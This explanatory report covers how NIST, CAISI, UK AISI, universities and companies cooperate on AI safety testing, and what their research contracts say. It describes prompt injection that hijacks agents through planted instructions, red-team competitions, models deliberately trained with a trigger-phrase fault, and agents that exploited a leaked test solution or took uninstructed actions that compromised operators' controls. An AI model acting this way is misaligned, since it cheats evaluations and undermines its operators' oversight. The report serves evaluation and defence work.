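# University, industry and government partnerships in AI safety evaluation, and access to proprietary models

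## Who works together on AI safety testing, and what do they keep confidential?

AI safety evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers check whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous chemical, or whether a user can get around its safeguards. Governments, universities, AI companies and specialist testing organisations do much of this work together, because none of them has everything a test requires. Companies own nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. University researchers have devised many of the tests, and governments hold classified information about weapons and hostile hackers.

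One US government test of the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet involved a company, a university and a federal agency. Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, developed the model, and researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, developed the test, AgentDojo. The US AI Safety Institute ran the test. The institute is a small testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It has since changed its name twice, and its latest agreements with developers use the first new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

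AgentDojo tests AI agents, which are models connected to software tools that let them read email, open files or browse websites. NIST explains that an agent usually receives its developer's instructions and the material for the task in one combined input. An attacker can therefore "hijack" the agent into doing a different and possibly harmful task by planting instructions in an email or web page it will read. The institute's staff also adapted the Zurich code for their own use. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the public record of that adaptation, lists four extensions. One connects the test to Inspect, a program for running evaluations from the British government's own testing body.

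This partnership was relatively easy because the Zurich researchers had published their test as open-source code, so nobody had to negotiate over it. Only the model was proprietary, meaning its owner controlled who could use or inspect it.

Another evaluation of the same model involved much more secrecy. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US institute and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had the new Claude for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before its public release in October 2024. The Americans set the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, slightly fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and the new Claude came out ahead on the "apprentice" level tasks, by 36% to 29%. NIST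 warned that such small differences may fall within the margin of error. An outside researcher trying to decide which result to believe could rerun the American challenges but not most of the British ones. UK AISI also tested the model's knowledge of biology and did not publish the results.

### What each participant needs, and what it withholds

Four kinds of participant turn up in these arrangements: developers, universities, independent evaluators and government institutes.

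A developer, the company that trains a model, guards the model's weights most closely. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company and retrain it until its safeguards no longer work. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Developers also withhold the capabilities of unannounced models and the details of their training data and methods, which competitors would like to have.

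Above all, a developer needs outsiders to produce results that other people will believe. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published scores on benchmarks (standardised tests) that put its V4 model roughly level with the leading American models. CAISI then ran its own evaluation, and NIST reported that V4 lagged behind the American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek's report had left out. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose the unflattering ones after seeing the scores. That protection is incomplete because CAISI still drew up the list, and one of its jobs is to tell the US government how American companies compare with foreign rivals. Its result is better evidence than DeepSeek's own selection, but it would be stronger if a body with no national stake had repeated the evaluation.

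Universities supply methods and expertise, as ETH Zurich did. Academic researchers generally want to publish, because colleagues can only check and build on work they can read, and because academic careers depend on publication. They seldom have a frontier model of their own, so they rely on a company for one to study. They have fewer secrets than the other participants, but they may still withhold test questions or scoring code.

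Those are held back because a test becomes less reliable once it is published. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, and if that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Even when a test is kept out of the training data, an agent can still find the answer during the test by searching the web or reading a stray file. NIST calls this solution contamination. CAISI's own staff discovered that agents had found the solution to a challenge from Cybench, a public collection of hacking tasks, in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

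Independent evaluators, outside organisations that specialise in testing, have built much of their work around this problem. Some are nonprofits, such as METR in California, and others are businesses. Irregular, a testing lab, works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Another company, Scale AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 after developing it with the US centre. DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale has run about 30 frontier models through it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the questions had to be "held out", meaning kept where no model could have seen them. By his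 account, Scale knew how to build evaluations, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring people together. The government also chose chemistry as the subject. Fenkell's firm hopes to build many more such tests for the government, but the division of labour he described is plausible.

NIST has adopted the same principle. In July 2026 it launched a programme that grades models on data that NIST alone supplies, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). This kind of secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Evaluators can partly make up for this by publishing other parts of the test. For example, the technical report on the Claude pre-deployment evaluation (NIST, 2024) has an appendix with the prompt for the model that marked answers in the US institute's safeguard tests, so readers can judge the marking scheme without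 seeing every question.

Government institutes are the fourth kind of participant, and the two that matter most here are CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is far too little to build a frontier model, so CAISI depends on developers for models and often on others for tests. In return, it offers them a link to the parts of government that know about threats. A university chemist can write a hard question about synthesis but may be unable to tell whether the answer is the piece of information that an actual weapons programme lacks. Officials who do know usually cannot put that information in a public benchmark.

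Governments also withhold findings. UK AISI did not report the biology results of its Claude test and gave no reason in its published summary. One possible reason is that a detailed account of what a model can do in biology might serve as a guide for misuse. Risk of misuse is a less convincing explanation when an institute stops reporting altogether. AP reported in November 2026 that the US centre had stopped publishing its evaluation reports, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

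### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

News reports use words such as "partnership" and "collaboration" for at least three arrangements: a broad consortium, a bilateral testing agreement, and a company's own programme for outside researchers. These arrangements differ in who may join and, more importantly, in whether anyone can test an unreleased model.

The main American consortium is the NIST consortium, whose members work on methods and standards. In its 2023 notice inviting organisations to join, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST asked for technical expertise and for "products, data, and/or models". Companies, universities, nonprofits and other government agencies could apply. Those that NIST accepts normally sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a US contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside parties.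 Six groups were due to start or resume work in August 2026 on subjects including draft testing standards, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. It is hard to establish what the members had achieved before then. NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that the agency had not published any record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

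A bilateral agreement is a deal between a government institute and one named developer, and its purpose is to let the government test that developer's models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the American version. CAISI evaluates models before and after their release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public had still not seen. Developers often give CAISI a version with weakened safeguards or none. They do so because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question reveals little about whether it could have answered. Specialists from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. (Executive Order 14409 has since added a separate route to early access, for models with advanced cyber capabilities.)

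Joining the consortium gives an organisation no access under these bilateral agreements. A university could draft a testing standard with a large developer's engineers and still have no right to test that developer's next model. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* sets out the only wording that members may use in public about their membership, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members may contribute models to joint projects, as the 2023 notice invited them to do, but neither the notice nor the FAQs requires a developer to give other members access to an unreleased model.

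Part of the confusion arises because the same type of contract, a CRADA, covers different arrangements. Consortium members sign CRADAs, but Scale signed its own with the government and used it to build a test, DualChem. A CRADA means that a federal laboratory and an outside party have agreed to do research together. Whether the outside party may use a particular model depends on the terms.

The third arrangement is a developer's own programme for outside researchers, which need not involve a government. The company decides whom to admit, what they may study and for how long, and usually gives them access through its API, sometimes with free credit. If the model is unreleased, the company may also ask researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal specified information. Such a programme can include academics whom a government agreement leaves out. Its weakness is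 that the company chooses who tests its models and can refuse to readmit those researchers.

A single project can involve several kinds of participant and not fit neatly into any of these arrangements. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a joint paper by CAISI, UK AISI, several frontier developers and a company called Gray Swan on a competition in which contestants devised attacks on AI agents. Because the competition was open to the public, it drew on far more people than any institute employs. The contestants did not have the access that a government evaluator has when a developer provides an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

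### How the arrangements developed

NIST called for consortium members in November 2023. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and in June the US institute became CAISI under a plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and later that month the consortium dropped "Safety Institute" from its name to become the NIST AI Consortium. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". After that order, and by the time CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White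 House* appeared on 12 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it, as the May announcement did, as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing and joint research.

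## What do universities contribute to government-led AI safety work?

Universities mainly contribute people who know how to design tests and interpret the results. That expertise was enough to qualify for the NIST consortium. In its 2023 call for members, NIST asked for expertise in at least one of 17 fields. Some were technical, such as red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Others came from the social sciences, including economics and psychometrics (the study of measuring knowledge, abilities and attitudes). NIST also wanted models, data, products, infrastructure for joint projects, and space to host researchers and workshops, but applicants didn't need to have all of these.

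NIST's current call lists 11 fields. It adds security vulnerabilities and removes seven earlier fields: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red teaming, human-AI teaming, fairness, and socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. The change does not necessarily exclude anyone, since a red-teaming specialist, for example, could still apply under the broader heading of testing and evaluation. But some universities joined in 2024 to work on subjects that NIST later removed.

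### What universities said they would bring

When the consortium launched in February 2024, NIST published members' statements online. Twenty-two came from universities or university centres, including two from the University of Oklahoma and one from the Atlanta University Center, whose data science initiative serves historically Black colleges and universities.

Of the 22 universities, only Stanford named a tool. It mentioned HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which runs different models through the same tasks so that readers can compare their scores. Stanford cited HELM as part of its record in designing benchmarks and did not explicitly offer it to the consortium. No university named a dataset, an algorithm or a model.

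The other 21 statements offered expertise or more general support. Four universities named their areas of expertise. For example, American University named AI and analytics, and the University of Pittsburgh named education, healthcare and societal computing. The University of Southern California came closest to describing a resource. It offered expertise in "evaluation testbeds", which are controlled environments for running tests, but didn't identify a particular one. Cornell referred to tools its researchers develop without naming any. Most of the rest promised to collaborate or simply welcomed the project.

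Some companies were more specific. Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up, described LangCheck, its open-source toolkit for evaluating applications built on language models, and said it looked forward to contributing its technology. Kitware planned to contribute open-source tools for testing AI systems and explaining their decisions. Civic Hacker offered staff, software and prototypes. NIST's page has no statement from Nvidia, but the trade publication The Fast Mode reported that Nvidia planned to use its computing resources and several of its open-source tools for safety, red teaming and security.

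This contrast probably reflects what each organisation offers. A company that sells testing software benefits from naming its product, while much of what a professor offers is knowledge of how to do the work. But companies were not always more forthcoming. Google, Meta and Microsoft welcomed the consortium in terms as general as those of most universities, and none of them offered a model.

The statements are weak evidence of what members later contributed, since most are only a few sentences written for a launch. The letters of interest would be a better record, because NIST required applicants to list in them the expertise, products, services and data they would use in the consortium. Some universities also gave more detail in their own announcements.

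### What five universities had to offer

The University at Albany, a public university in New York, focused its statement to NIST mostly on teaching AI across the campus. Nolan (2024), in *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, described two assets that were more tangible, the university's supercomputers and its Center for Advanced Red Teaming. Albany launched the centre in 2019, and the centre's staff have run exercises on four continents for governments and companies. Its director, Brandon Behlendorf, said they could help make AI red teaming "rigorous, scientific and consistent".

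Consistency would be valuable because two red teams with different amounts of time and skill can attack the same model and reach opposite conclusions about its safety. For NIST and other members to use the centre's experience, its staff would need to run exercises with them or write down their methods. Nolan does not say who funds the centre or on what terms other members could use the supercomputers. His article appeared on the day of the launch, so it is evidence of what was offered but not of whether anyone used it.

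The funding is clearer at Maryland, where two institutes led the consortium work. One is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which Maryland runs with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. According to the University of Maryland, TRAILS began in 2023 with a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation and NIST. NIST was drawing on research it had already helped fund. TRAILS aims to give people who have had little say in AI a part in designing and governing it, and has put $1.5 million into eight smaller projects for that purpose.

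After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, NIST asked for outside advice, and TRAILS faculty sent detailed responses on subjects such as how to involve the public in AI design. This is the best-documented contribution from any of the five universities, though it was advice to NIST and not a product of the consortium. Maryland's other institute, the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), works for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

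Buffalo offered many researchers. University at Buffalo's *UB joins federal government-led effort to boost AI safety* (2024) describes an institute of roughly 100 scholars, working on subjects from machine learning to privacy and law, and a robotics centre that studies the safety of autonomous machines. It names no tool or dataset that either would supply. The announcement also mentions Empire AI, a proposed $400 million project for AI research and education in New York State, but Buffalo did not offer that to NIST. The dean of engineering, Kemper Lewis, emphasised that his faculty would work alongside leading technology companies and government officials, which may be a good reason for a university without a frontier model to join.

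The University of South Carolina listed its team members but no tools. Six of the eight original members came from engineering, one from journalism and one from law. Texas A&M University's *Making AI Safer* describes a broader team, drawn from eight colleges and centres, including the schools of public health and architecture. This mix makes sense for some evaluations. If a model gives wrong medical advice, a computer scientist can measure how often, but a public health researcher can better judge which mistakes would hurt patients.

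Membership of the consortium shows that a university offered something relevant and passed NIST's screening before joining, but it doesn't show that NIST compared the university's methods with anyone else's and found them better. In its 2023 notice, NIST said that it would select organisations that submitted complete letters "on a first come, first served basis", and it repeated that rule in May 2026. University announcements, however, often present membership as recognition of the university's strength. Texas A&M, for example, wrote that the consortium chose members for their ability to deliver the necessary research.

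### Useful work without a frontier model

Universities seldom have a frontier model to contribute, because training one takes a very large number of specialised chips and engineers to keep them working. The $20 million for TRAILS had to support an institute across four main universities, and Empire AI's proposed $400 million was for institutions across a state.

A smaller model can still help researchers check whether an evaluation works. If a university team trains one to behave well except when a certain phrase appears in its instructions, the researchers know exactly what the fault is and can check whether an evaluation finds it. They couldn't do this with a company's model unless the company let them retrain it. A small model is also cheap to run thousands of times, and the university can let other researchers inspect every part of it.

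Results from a small model may not carry over to a frontier model. If the small model can't plan a long cyberattack, for instance, researchers can't use it to test whether safeguards would stop a more capable model from carrying one out. Even when a method works on small models, researchers still need to test it on a large one, and universities usually depend on a developer for that.

Test sets are easier to transfer because a university can write the questions and scoring rules without owning any model, and a government can then run them on models the university will never see. One example is AgentDojo, which the US institute took from ETH Zurich. The university's subject experts can judge whether the questions are correct, and psychometrics specialists can ask whether they measure the right ability. A chemistry test made up mostly of definition questions, for example, could give a high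 score to a model that is bad at planning experiments.

Universities can also help build risk-scoring tools, which turn test results into a judgement about how serious a problem is. In a simple version, reviewers read a model's answers, label each one for the harm it might do, and combine the labels into a score. This only works if different reviewers tend to give the same answer the same label. One of the consortium's task groups is due to work on this kind of annotation. NIST intends the work to support a toolkit for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), one of its evaluation programmes.

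### University centres that do restricted work

Some evaluations use material that an ordinary university department cannot hold. To see classified information in the United States, a researcher must have a security clearance, which involves a background check, and must need that particular information for their work. They must also work in approved rooms and on approved computers. In most departments, however, students and visitors from many countries share the laboratories, and researchers expect to publish what they find.

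Several universities run separate centres for government work. One is Maryland's ARLIS, a University Affiliated Research Center. The Defense Department gives this status to university laboratories whose expertise it wants to keep available over the long term. The University of Maryland says ARLIS works on research, policy, outreach and workforce training in AI for the department and the intelligence agencies.

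MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute have a related status. Both are federally funded research and development centres that universities operate for the Defense Department. Lincoln Laboratory develops technology for national security, while the Software Engineering Institute specialises in software and cybersecurity. Under federal procurement rules, such centres can have more access than ordinary contractors to sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data. In return, they must stay free of conflicts of interest, and the government does not intend them to use this access to compete with private companies.

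An AI developer might find these conditions reassuring too, since it would not want a future competitor to examine its unreleased model. This is one argument for proposals to use the centres to assess frontier models. But a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to a company's secrets, so a cleared engineer at ARLIS would still need the developer's agreement, or some legal authority, to test its model. ARLIS's access to classified threat reports also doesn't extend to researchers elsewhere at the University of Maryland.

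Researchers at restricted centres may be able to test a model against real intelligence about an adversary, but other scientists may never see enough of the work to check it. Ordinary departments can publish more openly but are less likely to have access to such intelligence. A government that wants realistic tests and public scrutiny therefore has reason to use both kinds of institution. Maryland brought one of each into the consortium, although its announcement doesn't describe any joint work between them.

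### Grants and joint studies in Britain

UK AISI has a more direct relationship with some academics because it pays for their research, whereas an American university that applies to join the NIST consortium has to say what resources it will bring. In 2024 UK AISI launched systemic safety grants with UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The grants support work on how society can withstand problems such as deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a university can contribute without access to an unreleased model.

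The British institute also carries out studies with university researchers, including work with the University of Oxford on how well AI systems persuade people. This research draws on academic skills that have little to do with building models, including recruiting participants, choosing a fair human comparison and deciding what counts as a change in someone's behaviour.

### What the NIST consortium has produced

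Results from the American consortium are hard to identify. In 2024 its members planned to work in five areas, which Texas A&M University listed as risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, tests of harmful capabilities, guidelines for adversarial evaluation, and stress tests of models that might threaten security. By July 2026 NIST was preparing six task groups, including one on annotation.

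Two of the other groups will produce documentation templates and "zero drafts", which are early versions of testing standards that NIST will pass to the private-sector bodies that develop formal standards. A third group will identify gaps in the science of evaluation, and a fourth will share methods relevant to chemical and biological security. The last will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information from language models. Universities could plausibly help with all of these, but NIST describes only what the groups are supposed to do.

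*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the clearest sign of activity since August. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The practices cover the whole course of an incident, from technical controls and monitoring beforehand to notifying the government afterwards. One of them is to verify that containment works before letting the agents resume.

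ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, gave feedback on the document. This was a real but limited contribution, because the three agencies wrote the practices. The article doesn't name the members who commented, so readers can't tell from it whether any university took part, and it doesn't describe what the agencies changed in response.

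Universities may not have been the main participants in NIST's Task Group 8. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST planned the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. Few university departments do this work, although specialist evaluators and the large developers do. Academics could also contribute through a NIST workshop on AI incidents, which attracted more than 400 participants from universities, companies, government and elsewhere. That workshop led to the road map, but it was not a consortium meeting.

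The consortium may have achieved more than this. FedScoop reported on the lack of public records and concluded only that the work was difficult to track. Members could have improved NIST's guidance through unpublished comments. Without public records, however, outsiders can't connect a university's offer in 2024 to anything that NIST later used.

NIST's latest invitation gives little reason to expect fuller public records. NIST has dropped the promise of openness it made in the 2023 notice. It promises members, but not the public, a complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes.

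## What do members sign when they join the NIST consortium?

Organisations that join the NIST consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Its terms set who owns the tools that members contribute, who may look at them and when anyone may publish the results. NIST published a reference copy of the contract in December 2023. It has since amended the terms but gives the current template only to applicants who qualify, so the 2023 copy is still the most detailed public guide to what members agree to.

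Congress set the rules for all such contracts in *Cooperative research and development agreements* (15 U.S.C. 3710a). The statute allows a federal laboratory to do joint research with companies, state governments, universities and other nonprofits. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and inventions, but it can't give its partners money. A university that joins the consortium must therefore find its own funds for its researchers' time.

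A member may also have to pay NIST. Clause 3.5 and Appendix A of the 2023 contract cover the membership fee and how long the agreement lasts. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of NIST's latest call for members, says there is "no cost to join". NIST's announcement and FAQ don't mention fees, so an applicant should check the template before relying on that claim.

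An example makes the other clauses easier to follow. Suppose a university has written a risk-scoring algorithm that rates each sentence of a chatbot's answer for the harm it could do, then averages the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The university contributes the algorithm to the consortium, and another member, a software company, tests it on answers from its own chatbot. The company finds that a long answer can get a low score even when one sentence contains dangerous instructions, because the harmless sentences bring the average down. The university and the company then work out a better method, which uses the rating of the most harmful sentence instead of the average.

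Under the 2023 contract, the rights would probably fall as follows.

| | Who owns it? | Who may see it? | Who may change it? | Who may publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original algorithm | The university | NIST and its contractors, plus any member that makes a separate agreement with the university | The university, or a member with its permission | The university |
| The report on the company's tests | Nobody, because it enters the public domain | Members at first, then everyone | Anyone, after release | Members, after the consortium's collective results appear and a 30-day review |
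| The improved method | Nobody, because it enters the public domain | Members at first, then everyone | Anyone, except for parts copied from the original algorithm | Members, on the same conditions as the report |

### Who may see the algorithm?

Clause 4.1 limits who may see a member's proprietary information, and clause 3.4 covers the contractors that NIST hires. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), another part of NIST, runs its own consortia, and its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* shows how NIST handles contractors there. NIST periodically asks for an updated list of the contractor's team, and members can ask to see it. However, NIST does not accept responsibility for the contractors' conduct. Under similar terms, a university could find out who had access to its algorithm, but it might have to pursue the contractor itself if someone leaked it.

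Membership alone doesn't give the company access to the algorithm. Under clause 4.2, members that want to exchange proprietary information make a separate agreement. This is a sensible precaution in a group of more than 280 organisations, some of which compete with one another. It also lets the university set its own conditions, such as requiring the company to delete the program after the tests. In return, the company might want the university to promise not to show anyone the worst answers from the company's chatbot.

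Clause 4.1 also makes an exception for freedom-of-information law. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and NIST can't use a contract to withhold a record that the Act requires it to release. The Act doesn't cover copies that only the company or the university holds, but a state's public-records law may apply to files that a state university receives from the company.

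### What does "exclusively at private expense" mean for a university?

The contract treats the algorithm as proprietary information only if the university developed it "exclusively at private expense". This is probably the contract's most awkward phrase for a university. A software company that paid its programmers from sales revenue can easily meet the condition, but university projects often combine several sources of money. For example, a foundation may have paid for the professor's summer while a federal grant supported the doctoral student who wrote most of the code. Read literally, "exclusively" disqualifies the whole algorithm even if the federal grant covered only a small part of the cost.

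This could affect the research that NIST most wants universities to bring. For example, any tool that researchers at Maryland's TRAILS institute built with its federal grant would fail the test. It is also unclear whether state-funded work would pass, since money from a state legislature isn't federal but is hard to describe as private.

Defense Department procurement rules use almost the same phrase but apply it more generously, to the smallest part of a product that is practical to separate from the rest. A privately funded component can therefore qualify even when the government paid for everything around it. A university could ask NIST to apply the phrase the same way and protect its privately funded rating formula, though not the code that the student wrote. NIST wouldn't have to agree, because the defense rules don't govern its research agreements.

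NIST (2018) used the phrase in its standard CRADA, and it also appears in the NCCoE contract, so it is not specific to AI. But both contracts define proprietary information more broadly, expressly including data that a member creates alone at its own research facilities during the joint work. The AI consortium's 2023 definition omits this provision. If the university's staff labelled 5,000 chatbot answers in their own laboratory to help with the company's tests, they would have a weaker claim to keep those labels confidential than under NIST's standard contract.

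An algorithm that fails the private-expense test still belongs to the university. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities can usually keep the inventions they make with federal grants, although the government gets a licence to use them. But the university loses the protection that clause 4.1 gives to proprietary information.

### What protection does the law still give?

The CRADA statute forbids the disclosure of trade secrets, and of confidential commercial or financial information, that a laboratory obtains from an outside party during joint research, regardless of who funded their development. NIST may therefore be barred from releasing an algorithm that a university developed partly on federal grants, even if the algorithm falls outside the contract's definition.

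Courts have enforced this protection. In a 2013 patent case summarised by Midpage, a legal research service, the plaintiff, Hitkansut, wanted its expert to see confidential technical information. The other side objected that she was affiliated with a competitor of the CRADA partners, and the court refused to let her see it. The court cited, among other decisions, a 2008 ruling that the statute prohibits the disclosure of private CRADA information.

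Another part of the U.S. Code section lets the laboratory's director protect information produced by the joint research for up to five years, if it would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had an outside party supplied it. A court read this provision broadly in 1996, according to Midpage's summary. The provision could cover the improved scoring method while the university and the company are still working on it. But the director may choose not to protect it, and either way members commit in the contract to putting the finished method in the public domain.

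The statute's value to the university depends largely on the word "commercial". Its categories come from a FOIA exemption that covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential. *Exemption 4*, the Department of Justice's guide for federal agencies, notes that the federal appeals court in Washington has adopted a fairly narrow definition of a trade secret, which requires the secret to be commercially valuable and have a use in producing goods for trade. A scoring algorithm that the university licenses to companies has some chance of qualifying, but one that it uses only for research has much less.

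In 1974, the same court held in *Washington Research Project v. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare* that the research designs in scientists' grant applications were not commercial information, because a noncommercial scientist is not engaged in trade. A university can more easily distinguish its case if it has already licensed its algorithm or is negotiating to do so.

The university must also show that the information is confidential. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The contract's narrow definition could also hurt the university here, because if the algorithm isn't proprietary information under clause 4.1, the university may struggle to identify any such assurance from NIST.

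The statute and FOIA govern what the government releases, so they do little to stop the company from passing the algorithm on. To prevent that, the university needs the separate agreement under clause 4.2, which can define the algorithm as confidential regardless of who funded it. The university could also keep the program on its own server and send the company only the scores, which would make a leak much less likely.

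NIST warns applicants not to put proprietary information in their letters of interest, because it won't treat anything in them as proprietary. The university's letter should describe what the algorithm does without revealing how it works.

### May another member change a contributed tool?

Clause 5.2 lets members keep ownership of what they contribute. Clause 5.3 forbids other members from modifying a contribution or reverse-engineering it, which means working out how it is built by taking it apart or studying its behaviour. The company can therefore run the university's program and report that long answers get misleading scores, but it can't edit the code to replace the average. The university would have to make the change or give the company permission. The company could instead write its own program, provided it didn't copy or reverse-engineer the university's.

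Software usually comes with a licence that the user accepts by clicking a button. Clause 7.1 gives the CRADA priority over these licences. If the university's download page required every user to send back their results, for example, the company could ignore that condition when working for the consortium. Members therefore don't need a lawyer to check the licence for every download, but the university can't rely on its usual conditions.

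A very permissive licence could create the opposite problem. Many academic tools are open source, so anyone may modify them. If clause 7.1 applied to an open-source licence, consortium members might have less freedom to change the tool than the general public. NIST is unlikely to have intended that. A university could avoid the argument by confirming in writing that its open-source licence still applies.

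### Does the ban hinder adversarial testing?

The ban on modification and reverse-engineering matters more when a member contributes an AI model. Suppose the university contributes a small model with a planted fault, and other members want to attack the model to see whether their tests can find the fault.

Some of these tests would not breach clause 5.3. A tester with black-box access, who sees only the model's outputs, can write hostile prompts and record the answers without modifying anything. Few people would call this reverse-engineering. The case is less clear if the tester sends many thousands of prompts to reconstruct the model's hidden instructions, or uses the answers to train a copy.

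Tests that look inside the model are riskier under clause 5.3. With grey-box access, a tester sees some of the model's internal values and can use them to study how it reaches an answer. Researchers in this field often describe their work as reverse-engineering neural networks, so a cautious university lawyer might conclude that the clause forbids it. White-box access lets the tester see all of the internals and retrain the model. Retraining is plainly a modification, even if the tester only wants to know how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards.

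As written, clause 5.3 would allow most prompt-based attacks but would bar some of the most revealing tests unless the contributor agreed. The university in this example would have good reason to agree, since it built the model for others to examine. A company with a commercial model might refuse, and the other members would then learn little about what an attacker could do with a stolen copy.

Clause 7.1 could help testers. The terms of use for commercial AI services commonly forbid users to get around safeguards. If a company let members test its model through ordinary accounts, clause 7.1 would appear to override those terms and leave only the ban in clause 5.3. A tester who tricks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer gets around a safeguard without modifying the chatbot.

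So far this problem is mostly hypothetical, because Google, Meta and Microsoft did not offer a model in their public statements when the consortium launched. Clause 4.6 narrows it further by excluding national-security testing of specific models from the consortium's work. Members could develop a method for testing whether chatbots give dangerous advice about pathogens, but the government would need a different arrangement, such as CAISI's bilateral agreements with developers, to find out whether one developer's new model posed that threat.

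### Who owns the improved method?

Clause 5.1 dedicates the consortium's inventions and written work to the public domain, so anyone can use them without paying. If a university and a company developed a new scoring method through the consortium, neither could patent it.

The default in the CRADA statute is very different. An outside party can normally keep inventions its own employees make, in exchange for licensing the government to use them. For inventions the laboratory's employees make, it can normally choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field. Consortium members give up these advantages, which leaves them in a similar position to NIST's own staff, whose official writings have no copyright in the United States.

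There is a good case for this when the invention is a way of measuring something. If one company owned the best method of scoring harmful answers, it could refuse to let its competitors use it, and customers would find it harder to compare their chatbots. But members have less reason to do their most valuable work inside the consortium. The company could report the problem with long answers and then develop a solution elsewhere. If it used the same engineers for both, it might be hard to establish whether the solution came from the consortium's work and therefore belonged to the public.

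Public ownership of the improvement also doesn't extend to the algorithm it builds on. Suppose the university adds the new method to its existing program. Anyone may then score an answer by its most harmful sentence, using their own ratings, but the university still owns the code that rates each sentence, and others need its permission to copy that code. The university should therefore keep a dated copy of the algorithm from before it joined, to show which parts it already had.

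### When may members publish?

Clause 4.5 bars members from disclosing the consortium's work to outsiders until the collective results appear, and it provides for a 30-day review. Thirty days is short compared with the time a journal takes to accept a paper, but the wait for collective results is harder to plan around because it depends on NIST and other members.

If the university and the company finish their tests in the spring and write a paper about the misleading scores, they may have to hold it until other members complete work that has little to do with theirs. The wait could be long, because NIST dates the start of the consortium's work to January 2024 but did not expect its activities to "resume in earnest" until August 2026. A doctoral student who needed the paper to graduate might have to graduate late.

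Delaying publication can also harm other people. If companies outside the consortium already use the university's algorithm, they will keep trusting scores that its researchers know are misleading. There are reasons to coordinate publication, such as giving a developer time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but they don't apply to every result.

The university can protect its earlier research by publishing it before joining. That would put the description of the original algorithm beyond dispute, but the published material would no longer be confidential. Many academics would still choose to publish.

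### Liability and exports

Clause 7.2 contains an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Federal agencies generally can't make an open-ended promise of this kind, because the Antideficiency Act prevents them from committing money that Congress hasn't approved. An indemnity in a government contract therefore tends to come from the outside party.

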